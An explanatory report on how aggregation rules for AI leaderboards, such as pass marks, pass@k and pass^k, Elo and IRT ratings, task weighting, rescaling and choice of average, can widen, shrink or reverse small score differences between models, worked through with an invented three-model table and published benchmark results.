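# How aggregation rules turn small differences between AI models into large leaderboard gaps

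## How a leaderboard turns answers into ranks

A leaderboard is a public list that ranks AI models by their results on a test. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) counts it as one of the four parts of a benchmark, along with a problem to solve, a standard dataset and a metric. It also traces the format to DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which had the authority and money to make shared tests the norm in artificial intelligence. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues point out in *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) that organisations now use rank to choose models, researchers to claim records and funding bodies to assess progress.

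A leaderboard shows readers a ranked list of models. To produce it, the operator has to choose a procedure for turning thousands of graded answers into ranks. Given the same answers, one reasonable procedure can place two models nearly level, while another places them far apart or reverses their order.

### From an answer to a place on the list

An item is a single question or assignment, which a grader marks once per attempt. A task is a set of items for which the leaderboard reports one score, and several tasks make up a benchmark suite. In many sources, "task" instead means the single item, and "benchmark" or "dataset" means the set. SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, is one task in the sense used here. It has 500 items, so each extra item a model solves adds 0.2 percentage points to its score.

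A leaderboard turns answers into ranks in up to five steps: grade, combine, compare, rate and sort. Many leaderboards skip one or two. The Intelligence Index, a ranking from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, uses all five. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the details.

Graders mark each attempt, often by applying a pass mark. An attempt whose quality meets the pass mark counts as a success, and any other attempt earns nothing. Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the index's coding tests, runs a set of automatic checks and records a pass or a fail. GDP.pdf, which asks questions about long professional documents, gives credit only to an answer that meets every criterion on a list. AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit, equal to the percentage of objectives the model completed, but a model that broke a guardrail earns zero.

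Artificial Analysis ranks models by an index, which is a weighted average of nine tasks in four categories, with a quarter of the weight on each category. One of the nine, AA-Briefcase, sets long office projects whose presentation and depth of analysis have no natural percentage score. Language models acting as judges therefore compare two models' submissions for the same assignment and prefer one or declare a tie. A statistical procedure then converts the wins and losses, together with results from a pass/fail checklist, into a rating for each model. To fit that rating into the average, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and gives the result a weight of 15%. A lead of 100 rating points on AA-Briefcase therefore adds 0.75 of a point to the index, which runs to 100.

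An aggregation rule turns many scores or comparisons into one number or rank per model. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) formally defines it as a function that takes a table with one score for each model on each task and returns an ordering of the models. Some aggregation also happens earlier, when a grader reduces a dozen criteria to a single pass or fail.

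### Three models and five tasks

A small invented table shows how much the ranking depends on the aggregation rule. Three models take five tasks, and each score is the percentage of items the model answered correctly.

| Task | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 80 | 79 |
| 2 | 71 | 70 | 69 |
| 3 | 61 | 60 | 59 |
| 4 | 51 | 50 | 49 |
| 5 | 41 | 40 | 90 |

A leads B by one point everywhere. C trails both of them slightly on four tasks and wins the fifth by a wide margin.

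If the operator averages the scores, A's lead over B stays at one point. Other common rules widen it to 20 points (a pass mark), 50 points (win rates) or about 330 points (ratings from head-to-head wins). C ranks first when scores are averaged and last under win rates.

C's rank depends on whether the rule is cardinal or ordinal, a distinction that *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) borrows from voting theory, with models as the candidates and tasks as the voters. A cardinal rule uses the size of the scores. The average is the usual example. An ordinal rule uses only which model did better on each task, not by how much. Mean win rate is an ordinal rule. It is the share of comparisons, over all tasks and all other models on the list, that a model wins. If C's score on the fifth task changes from 90 to 42, C still wins that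 task, so every ordinal rule gives the same result as before, but the average drops C from first place to last.

HELM, a large benchmark suite from Stanford University, began with mean win rate because its tasks used different metrics, and averaging numbers on different scales is hard to justify. Its successor, HELM Capabilities, switched to the mean score in 2025. Gordienko and colleagues report that it switched because a model's win rate depends on which other models are on the list and can change a lot with small variations in score.

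The five tasks agree about A and B but disagree about C, which jumps between first and last. Zhang and Hardt found a similar pattern across seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks. The more the tasks in a suite disagreed about the order of the models, the more easily trivial changes altered the overall ranking.

### Odds and rating points

Ratings are based on odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model that solves 80% of items has odds of 4, and one that solves 50% has odds of 1. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. They are zero at 50%, and their value at 80% is as far above zero as their value at 20% is below it.

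A one-point gain in a model's percentage score multiplies its odds of success by much more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Going from 50% to 51% raises the odds from 1.00 to 1.04, while going from 98% to 99% roughly doubles them, from 49 to 99, because the model fails half as often.

Elo points, which come from chess, put odds of winning on a scale of their own. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula. If one model leads another by d points, its expected share of wins is

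1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A model with a 400-point lead has ten-to-one odds in its favor, so it is expected to win 91% of comparisons. A 200-point lead gives odds of about 3.2 to 1, and a 7-point lead gives a 51% chance of winning. These predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating would not change them.

Most such ratings come from two statistical models. The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor a strength and predicts wins from the ratio of strengths, so a competitor of strength 3 has 3-to-1 odds of beating one of strength 1. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams, estimates each AI model's ability and each item's difficulty together from right and wrong answers, so it needs no head-to-head contests. In its simplest version, the log-odds that an AI model solves an item equal the model's ability minus the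 item's difficulty.

### Four ways to state a distance

Reports describe the gap between two AI models in at least four ways, which readers easily confuse. A score gap is measured in test points, a rating gap in rating points, and a rank gap in positions on the list. A lag is how many months earlier the leading side had a model as good as the trailing side's current one.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and reported differences in scores, differences in ratings and a time lag. GPT-5.5 scored 6 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 34 points higher on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private. Its rating, which CAISI estimated with a form of item response theory (IRT), was 460 points higher (1260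 against 800). CAISI judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

Rank gaps depend on how crowded the list is. Arena (2026) is a leaderboard on which people vote between two models' replies; on 22 November it listed 427 models and more than nine million votes. In its text ranking that month, 15 rating points separated first place from third, while only five separated 33rd from 50th. Arena also gives each model a rank interval, the range of positions it could plausibly hold given the noise in the test. For the model in 33rd place, that range ran from 24th to 51st. If developers release ten more models of middling quality, the gap between two existing models in that part of the list can grow by ten ranks even though neither model has changed.

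### What it means to amplify a difference

A difference between two models has no single true size, so a rule that turns one point into 50 can't be said to exaggerate the true gap. One point is only the size of the gap on the percentage scale. Measurement theory classifies scales by which changes to the numbers preserve their meaning. On an ordinal scale, according to *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), any transformation that keeps the order is harmless. On an interval scale, differences also carry meaning, so only the unit or the zero point can change, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. There is no special reason to treat percent correct as an interval scale of ability. Replacing the percentages with log-odds keeps all models in the same order on each task but changes the size of the gaps between them.

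A rule amplifies a difference relative to some other scale, so whoever makes the chart has to name that scale. A lead of 330 rating points can't be compared directly with a lead of 1 percentage point because the units differ. Converting both to odds makes the comparison fairer. On each of the five tasks, A's odds of solving an item are between 4% and 7% higher than B's. A rating lead of 330 points means odds of nearly 7 to 1 that A beats B on a task. These are odds of two different events. The gap grows from the first to the second because the ratings count A's five wins out of five but ignore how narrow they were.

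Aggregation rules can also shrink a difference between models. With a pass mark of 75, A and B each pass one task, so A's lead disappears. In the Intelligence Index, a 100-point lead on AA-Briefcase, which is enough to win 64% of comparisons, adds less than one point to the total score.

Rules can also reverse a difference, as C's two placings show. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found real cases of this in HELM's results on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. They ranked 15 models on one subject by their average position on accuracy, speed and brevity, and Claude-3-Opus placed ahead of GPT-3.5. When they added a sixteenth model with the lowest accuracy of all, Claude-3-Opus fell behind GPT-3.5, although neither model's results had changed.

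### Three causes of a misleading gap

The choice of tasks can make a leaderboard gap misleading, regardless of the aggregation rule. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) warned that biased task selection can make some types of model look better than they deserve and hold back others. In a recent example from CAISI's report, DeepSeek's V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models some two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own technical report, but on CAISI's suite it matched a model about eight months old.

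Scores also contain random noise, because a test is only a sample of the items its authors could have written, and a model may do well on that sample by luck. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders tie at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues place 13 of the 173 models in a top tier within which the test can't reliably rank them.

From here on, this report covers the remaining cause, the aggregation rule. An evaluator needs different tasks to expose a biased choice of tasks and more items to reduce noise, but can expose the effect of the rule by recalculating from the existing table. More data would not remove this effect. With a million items in each task, A's one-point lead over B would be beyond doubt, and win rates would still turn it into 50 points.

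The choice of tasks and the aggregation rule are not completely separate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits a common ability scale to average scores from many benchmarks. It acknowledges that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would in effect double its weight. Such a split counts as part of the aggregation rule because the items and answers stay the same.

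Recalculating a leaderboard under a different rule does not always change the order. *DashArena* (2026), a benchmark in which models build interactive data dashboards, ranked eight models by Bradley–Terry ratings, by a closely related statistical method and by win rates, and got the same order each time. This agreement supports the order more than the size of the gaps, and the three rules are similar in that each uses only who won each comparison. Bradley–Terry ratings and win rates also agree on the table of A, B and C, placing A first, B second and C last, and only taking the average gives a different order.

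## Pass marks and all-or-nothing scoring of a task

Two models of nearly equal quality can come out level or far apart, depending on where the grader sets the pass mark.

### Moving the pass mark

Suppose the operator sets a pass mark of 51 for each task in the earlier table of models A, B and C, and reports the share of tasks each model passes. A passes four of the five tasks and scores 80%. B, which has 50 on the fourth task, passes three and scores 60%. If the operator lowers the pass mark to 50, B also passes the fourth task and both models score 80%.

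A and B have different pass rates at only five whole-number pass marks: 41, 51, 61, 71 and 81. The gap is 20 points at each of these, and the models tie at the other 95 marks between 1 and 100. Averaged over all hundred pass marks, the gap is one point, the same as the gap between the two models' average scores. The two gaps match because a task score of 81, for example, clears 81 of the hundred pass marks, so a model's average score always equals its pass rate averaged over all of them. An operator who picks one pass mark uses only one of the hundred pass rates in that average.

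Real tests contain many attempts of varying quality, which smooths out these jumps. Suppose graders could measure quality on a scale up to 100, and each model's attempts spread around its mean in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. One model has a mean of 65 and another has 60. With a pass mark of 62.5, they pass about 60% and 40% of attempts, so a 5-point difference in quality becomes a 20-point gap. With a pass mark of 80, they pass 6.7% and 2.3%. When pass rates are this low, the same results can be reported as a gap of 4.4 points or as the better model succeeding nearly three times as often.

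### When every step has to succeed

Stricter scoring gives credit only if every part of the work is right. Suppose a task has k steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake makes the result wrong. If mistakes are independent, the probabilities multiply, so the model completes the task with probability p^k. Two models that get 98% and 99% of single steps right then compare as follows.

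| Steps in the chain | 98% per step | 99% per step | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99% | 1 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 82% | 90% | 9 | 1.1 |
| 69 | 25% | 50% | 25 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 13% | 37% | 23 | 2.8 |
| 500 | 0.004% | 0.66% | 0.65 | 160 |

Over 100 steps, the weaker model makes two mistakes on average and the stronger one makes one, so the stronger model is much more likely to finish a run without a mistake. The gap between their scores in percentage points is largest at about 69 steps and then shrinks, because both models nearly always fail on very long chains. The ratio of the stronger model's score to the weaker model's keeps growing as the chain gets longer.

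All-or-nothing checklists like the one in GDP.pdf work the same way. A model that meets 97% of criteria would pass 74% of ten-criterion items, and one that meets 95% would pass 60%.

Success rates on real work differ from p^k for two reasons. A model may catch its own errors, and one that repairs half of them in effect has half the error rate. Mistakes also cluster. A model that misreads its instructions may get a dozen steps wrong in one assignment and make few mistakes elsewhere, so it completes more whole assignments than p^k would give for its average accuracy per step.

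A model also has to be larger before it appears to succeed when more parts of an answer must all be right. In *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, Alpay and Alakkad (2026) assume that a model's chance of error on one field of an answer shrinks as a power of its scale, with exponent α. If an answer needs k correct fields instead of one, the scale at which the model reaches a given threshold grows by a factor of k^(1/α). With α = 0.5, going from one field to four multiplies the required scale by 16. They also tested this on a panel of weak to middling current models. When an answer had several fields, the exact-match score, which credits only fully correct answers, stayed near zero until a single system passed the threshold, while a graded score on the same work rose smoothly.

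### Several tries at the same item

Language models give different answers when they attempt the same item repeatedly, so evaluators often run each item several times. Under pass@k, a model earns credit if any of its k attempts succeeds. Under pass^k, it earns credit only if all k succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

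The table applies both measures, with five attempts, to three pairs of models that are ten points apart on a single attempt.

| Success on one attempt | pass@5 | Gap | pass^5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 41% and 67% | 26 | 0.001% and 0.03% | 0.03 |
| 45% and 55% | 95% and 98% | 3 | 2% and 5% | 3 |
| 80% and 90% | 99.97% and 99.999% | 0.03 | 33% and 59% | 26 |

Two strong models will both succeed at least once in five attempts almost every time, so pass@5 nearly erases the gap between them. Pass^5 requires all five attempts to succeed, so the model that fails half as often scores much higher. For weak models, pass@5 widens the gap, while pass^5 pushes both scores close to zero. When success rates are between about one third and two thirds, both measures shrink a small gap.

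These figures assume that every item is equally hard for a given model, which is rarely true. Suppose one model always solves half the items and never solves the rest, while another has an even chance of solving each item. Both score 50% on single attempts. The first also scores 50% on pass@5 and pass^5, because its results are the same on every attempt. The second scores 97% on pass@5, 47 points ahead of the first, but 3% on pass^5, 47 points behind.

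A programmer with reliable automatic tests can discard four failed attempts and keep the one that works, so pass@5 describes what that programmer gets. An airline that lets a model issue refunds can't discard the failures this way, so pass^5 is closer to what it gets.

### The length of task a model can finish

The chain formula also works in reverse. An evaluator can fix a success rate q and ask how long a chain the model completes at that rate. Setting p^k = q and solving gives k = ln(q) / ln(p). When the error rate per step, e = 1 − p, is small, ln(p) is close to −e, so

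k ≈ −ln(q) / e.

Halving the error rate per step therefore doubles the length of the chain a model can complete. At a 50% success rate, the model with 98% accuracy per step completes chains of 34 steps, the model with 99% completes chains of 69, and a third model with 99.5% would complete chains of 138. As accuracy nears 100%, smaller and smaller gains in percentage points are enough to double the length.

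The time horizon, described in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), is a measure of this kind that uses human working time instead of a count of steps. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, paid people to attempt software tasks, with bonuses for speed or success, and took the geometric mean of the successful people's times as the length of each task (*Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*). It then gave the same tasks to AI models and estimated the task length at which each model succeeds half the time.

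For any success rate p, the formula is

time horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β),

where h is the length the model completes half the time and β describes how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. At 50% the bracket equals 1, and the horizon is h. At 80% the bracket equals one quarter, and the horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Claude Opus 4.6 led the published list on 21 February 2026, with a horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. METR calculated both figures before early March, when it corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. It had included an extra penalty term, which kept it from finding the best-fitting values of h and β.

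The 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 was about 14 times as long as its 80% horizon. With a constant error rate per step, the ratio would be only 3.1 for any model. Success evidently declines with task length far more gradually than a constant error rate predicts, probably because tasks that take people the same time differ in difficulty for a model, so it fails some short tasks and finishes some long ones.

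Because β differs between models, the choice of success rate also changes the gap between them. The forum post *tdko's shortform* gives 2025 figures for two OpenAI models. At 50% success, GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and o3's was 1 hour 32 minutes, a lead of 49%. At 80% success, the horizons were 25 and 20 minutes, a lead of 25%. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the 80% figures are off by an order of magnitude.

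A time horizon has no upper limit, unlike a pass rate, which cannot exceed 100%. This difference matters for the scales in "Ability scales fitted to test results, and gaps stated in months".

### Pass rates and graded scores on real work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports both a pass mark and a graded measure for AI agents on the same 240 freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, game development and audio production. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compared each AI submission with the professional's work and judged whether a reasonable client would accept the submission. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In a separate exercise, evaluators compared submissions from two AI agents and chose the one closer to completing the project, or the better one if both had completed it. Mazeika and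 colleagues turned those choices into Elo ratings, with the human professionals fixed at 1,000. They also added up the fees for the projects each agent completed.

| Agent | Automation rate | Elo rating | Fees earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 509 | $1,720 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 468 | $858 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 441 | $1,280 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 436 | $1,180 |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 454 | $520 |
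| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 411 | $210 |

Manus's automation rate is three times Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but the difference is only 1.7 percentage points. Its Elo rating is 98 points higher, which means it wins 64% of direct comparisons. ChatGPT agent ranks fifth by automation rate and third by Elo rating because it completed fewer projects than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, but its failed attempts came closer to succeeding. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have the same automation rate, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 50% more because it completed better-paid projects.

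The automation rates are based on very few successes. One project is worth about 0.4 points, so Manus's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro is about four projects. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed on 94.4% of pass/fail judgments, but when nearly every project fails, evaluators would often agree by chance. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree 94% of the time. The team also audited every submission marked as a success, which is a better safeguard. The Elo comparisons use information from all the projects, including those no agent completed, and Mazeika and colleagues recommend them for tracking partial progress.

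The two measures are also only loosely consistent. Under the paper's definitions, an agent's automation rate is its chance of winning or tying against the human professional. Manus's rating is 491 points below the human rating, which predicts that it would win 5.6% of those comparisons, more than double its automation rate.

Pass rates have since risen well above zero. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026), in *AI打工大排行*, reported pass rates from a July 2026 update of 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Some of that gap may come from different spending limits, which were $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others. The Center for AI Safety, which helped create the index, also tried replacing the human evaluators with AI ones. The AI evaluators ranked the models roughly correctly but overstated GPT-5.5's pass rate almost threefold. A lenient evaluator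 has the same effect as a lower pass mark, and when few attempts succeed, a small change in leniency can multiply the pass rate. The update also bears on the time horizon, because the projects that took people longer were not harder for AI, unlike in programming.

In November, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported a score of 41.3% on the index for Fable 5.2, against about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On the bell-curve assumption used above, this 20-point lead implies a difference in average quality of about 0.6 standard deviations. Manus's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro a year earlier was only 1.7 points (2.5% against 0.8%), but it implies a similar difference of about 0.45. Much of the apparent growth in the gap would then come from models moving toward the pass mark, where the same difference in quality produces more points.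 The calculation is rough, since the earlier rates depend on a handful of projects and nobody has shown that quality follows a bell curve.

The contrast was even starker when the research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged them by the standards it applies to employees. In the October 2026 round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead with an average of 65% on the graders' scoring guide (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The next month, Hong (2026) reported on six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the employee standard on any task, so all six tied at zero by that pass mark. But on the graded averages, Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 65%.

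Both results could be useful to an employer. If Epoch AI wanted to hand over a task without checking the work, the two models were equally unsuitable. If it wanted a draft for an employee to finish, the graded average suggests that Fable 5.2 would leave less to do, though the last 18% of the work may be the hardest part. A lower pass mark would have produced a third result, because two Claude models reached the level Epoch AI expects of a contractor on one task, analyzing a data center.

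### The dispute over emergent abilities

The arithmetic of exact match is also central to the debate over whether language models gain abilities suddenly. Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness usually comes from the researcher's choice of metric.

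Their explanation starts from the token, the unit of text a model produces, which can be a single digit in the answer to a sum. As models grow, their error in predicting the next token falls smoothly, so the probability p of getting one digit right rises smoothly. Exact-match scoring counts an answer as correct only if all L digits are right, which has a probability of about p^L. For a five-digit answer, models that get 30%, 50%, 80% and 95% of digits right would score 0.2%, 3%, 33% and 77%. Plotted against model size, these scores look flat for a long stretch and then leap. The expected number of wrong digits falls steadily over the same range, from 3.5 to 2.5, 1 and 0.25.

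Small test sets make the leap look sharper. A model with a true score of 0.2% has a 78% chance of getting nothing right on a test of 100 sums, and a researcher could easily conclude that it can't add at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation by having OpenAI's GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact match, performance jumped with model size when answers had four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs by edit distance, which counts the tokens that must change to make an answer correct, performance rose smoothly instead. With more test items, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match.

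They also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks on which other researchers had labeled abilities as emergent. More than 92% of the labels involved two metrics: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit if the model's most probable option is correct and no credit otherwise. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer. They also produced apparent jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a suitable metric.

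These results show that a metric can make smooth progress look like a jump, but several later studies found some jumps that remain when the metric changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and plotted their test results against training loss (the average error in predicting text) instead of model size. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four (two sets of exams and two sets of math word problems), models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

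Du and colleagues then rescored the exams with two continuous metrics, the probability the model gave to the correct option and the Brier score, and the turning point remained. The Brier score improved before that point, but only to the value a model gets by giving all four options equal probability, so the models had learned to guess more evenly but not to answer better.

That finding counts against part of the 2023 argument. Schaeffer and colleagues had named two marks of emergence, sharpness and unpredictability. In Du and colleagues' data, scores rise gradually after the turning point, so there is little sharpness. The unpredictability remains, because one can't tell from the flat stretch when improvement will begin. The evidence is narrower for the math problems, which Du and colleagues scored only by exact match.

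Other work looks for discontinuities in training itself. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. For example, models trained the same way from different random starting points can split into two separate groups, one with the ability and one without. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) uses continuous internal measurements and reports discontinuous behavior in small models. It also notes that Schaeffer and colleagues themselves allowed for some genuine discontinuities. The suddenness of emergent abilities is still contested in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

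Even when the metric alone creates the jump, the thresholded score can be the right one to report. Schaeffer and colleagues objected to inferring a jump in the model from a jump in the score. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) stresses that they never said researchers should stop using discontinuous metrics. A sum with four correct digits out of five is of little use to the person who needs it, and neither is a database move that stops at step 99 of 100. For people who need the whole task done, raising per-step accuracy from 98% to 99% nearly triples the number of 100-step jobs that get finished.

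That defense holds only if the pass mark is set where the work becomes useful and the test tasks are as long as the user's. A user whose jobs take ten steps would see a gap of nine points, not the 23 points found on 100 steps. The defense also fails where unfinished work has value, as with a draft report that a colleague can correct in an hour. Governments face the same issue when they write pass marks into safety rules, as discussed in "What regulators and government evaluators should require".

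Forecasters have more reason to prefer the graded score. In the five-digit example, someone watching only exact match would see almost no progress as accuracy per digit rose from 30% to 50%. Someone who knew the accuracy per digit could calculate that a further rise to 80% would let the model solve about a third of the sums.

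## Averaging scores across tasks

Models A, B and C in the table have plain averages of 61, 60 and 69.2 over five tasks. Without task 5, the averages are 66, 65 and 64, and C drops from first place to last. Anyone calculating such an average has to decide what gets equal weight, whether to rescale the scores first, which kind of average to use and how to handle missing scores.

### Equal weight for items, tasks or domains

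An average multiplies each task's score by a weight and adds up the results, with weights that sum to 1. If every item counts equally, a task's weight is its share of all the items. If every task counts equally, each of T tasks has a weight of 1/T. If every domain counts equally, each of D domains has a weight of 1/D, which its tasks share.

Suppose tasks 1 to 4 test programming and have 500 items each, while task 5 tests science and has 20 items.

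| What counts equally | Weight of task 5 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1% | 65.8 | 64.8 | 64.3 |
| Tasks | 20% | 61.0 | 60.0 | 69.2 |
| Domains | 50% | 53.5 | 52.5 | 77.0 |

A stays one point ahead of B under any weighting, because it leads by one point on every task. C comes first when task 5 has more than about 4% of the weight, and last when task 5 has less than 2%.

Counting items equally makes sense when a suite's mix of items resembles the user's own work. But a task's size often reflects how easy its items were to write. In the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the knowledge test AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions, and the physics test CritPt has 40. If every item counted equally, AA-Omniscience would make up 58% of the index and CritPt less than 1%. Artificial Analysis instead gives them weights of 15% and 10%. The drawback is that one CritPt problem counts as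 much as 25 questions on HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000 questions and the same 10% weight.

The choice of average can also change a model's score within one test. *Position* (Gilda and Gilda, 2026) cites a classifier of toxic comments that scored 89% on a standard accuracy measure when frequent categories dominated the average, but 68% when every category counted equally.

Weights can also reflect the kind of work a reader cares about. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indexes for different professions, each weighting abilities by how often they appear in that profession's tasks. In the finance and accounting index, multi-step office work counts for 30% and business knowledge for 25%.

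### Near-duplicate tasks

When every task counts equally, adding near-copies of a task gives it hidden extra weight, just as splitting a benchmark in two does. If the operator of the example leaderboard adds a near-copy of task 5, C's lead over A grows from 8.2 points to 15. Copies of the first four tasks help A, but the suite would need 25 such tasks in total, each with a two-point lead for A, to outweigh C's 49-point lead on task 5.

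Designers can create this hidden weight without meaning to, because popular skills attract many tests. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, give the example of two similar tasks in GLUE, an older language-understanding suite. The current Intelligence Index may contain another case. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has a 10% weight under coding and Terminal-Bench-Science has 15% under science, but in both the model works at a command line until automatic tests pass. If command-line skill largely determines both scores, it effectively has a 25% weight in the index.

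Berriaud and Wattenhofer propose weights that near-copies share. The designer places each task as a point in a space where distance measures how different two tasks are, then draws a ball of radius r around each point. Every location inside at least one ball has one vote, which it splits equally among the tasks whose balls cover it. A task's weight is its share of all the votes:

weight of task x = (1/V) × ∫ dz / n(z), integrated over the ball around x,

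where V is the total volume that the balls cover and n(z) is the number of balls covering location z.

For example, if three tasks lie on a line at positions 0, 10 and 10.2, and the radius is 1, the balls around the last two overlap almost completely. Those two tasks each get 26% of the weight, and the first gets 48%. Equal weights would give the two near-copies two thirds of the total.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that these weights have several useful properties in ordinary Euclidean space. Every task gets some weight, and tasks in symmetrical positions get the same weight. Near-copies get nearly equal weights, and small changes to the tasks change the weights only slightly. Adding a near-copy barely affects the weights of tasks far away from it. They also show that any weighting rule that respects symmetry and keeps a cluster's total weight nearly constant, however many copies it contains,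 must give some near-copies very different weights.

The designer has to supply both the distances and the radius. The correction works only at intermediate radii, because all tasks get equal weight when the radius is too small for any balls to overlap, and nearly equal weight when it is so large that the balls nearly coincide. Berriaud and Wattenhofer allow the designer to average over a range of radii, but someone still has to choose the range. They leave the choice of distance to other research. If a designer measured distance by how closely models' scores agree on two tasks, the weights would depend on which models took the test.

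### Rescaling the scores first

Raw percentages are easy to read, but the same percentage can mean different things on different tests. A model that guesses gets about 25% on a test with four options per question and 10% on a test with ten. Chance correction sets the guessing score c to zero:

corrected score = 100 × (s − c) / (100 − c).

On a four-option test, correcting for guessing turns 25% into 0 and 62.5% into 50. The correction also widens every gap between scores, by a third on a four-option test and by a ninth on a ten-option test, so tests that are easier to guess have slightly more influence on the average.

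Min–max rescaling sets the lowest score on each task to 0 and the highest to 100:

rescaled score = 100 × (s − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

On task 1, the scores of 81, 80 and 79 for models A, B and C become 100, 50 and 0, so a two-point spread fills the whole scale. On task 5, their scores of 41, 40 and 90 become 2, 0 and 100. If a weak model D joins the list with scores of 31, 21, 11, 1 and 40 on the five tasks, A, B and C get 100, 98 and 96 on task 1.

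| Model | Raw average | Min–max average | Min–max average with D on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61.0 | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| B | 60.0 | 40.0 | 78.4 |
| C | 69.2 | 20.0 | 96.8 |

Rescaling widens A's lead over B from one point to 40 and moves C from first place to last. Adding D, which does no better than any other model on any task, shrinks A's lead over B to two points and returns C to first place.

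Standardizing subtracts the task's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread:

standardized score = (s − mean) / standard deviation.

For the original three models, the averages become 0.84 for A, −0.15 for B and −0.70 for C. Standardized scores also change when models join or leave the list, though one extreme model usually affects them less than it affects min–max rescaled scores.

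The argument for both methods is that a raw average gives more influence to tasks on which models differ widely. Scores span 50 points on task 5 and only two on each of the others, so task 5 decides C's place even though all five tasks have the same nominal weight. Whether to correct this depends on what the small spreads mean. If all models are close to the ceiling and the remaining differences come from ambiguous questions, stretching them to the full scale mostly magnifies noise. If two points on a task represent a real difference in usefulness, leaving the scores unscaled gives that task almost no influence on the ranking.

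An operator can keep a model's score from depending on the other models by fixing the end points of the scale in advance, as Artificial Analysis does when it converts AA-Briefcase ratings. The company also freezes each model's rating when the model joins the index, so models added later do not change that rating's contribution.

### Means, medians and trimmed means

The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by their number, n. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the nth root. The median is the middle score, and a trimmed mean drops each model's highest and lowest scores before averaging the rest. An operator can also rank models by their worst score. In the example table, C ranks first under all five rules, about eight points ahead of A.

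| Summary | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 61.0 | 60.0 | 69.2 |
| Geometric mean | 59.3 | 58.3 | 67.7 |
| Median | 61 | 60 | 69 |
| Trimmed mean | 61 | 60 | 69 |
| Worst task | 41 | 40 | 49 |

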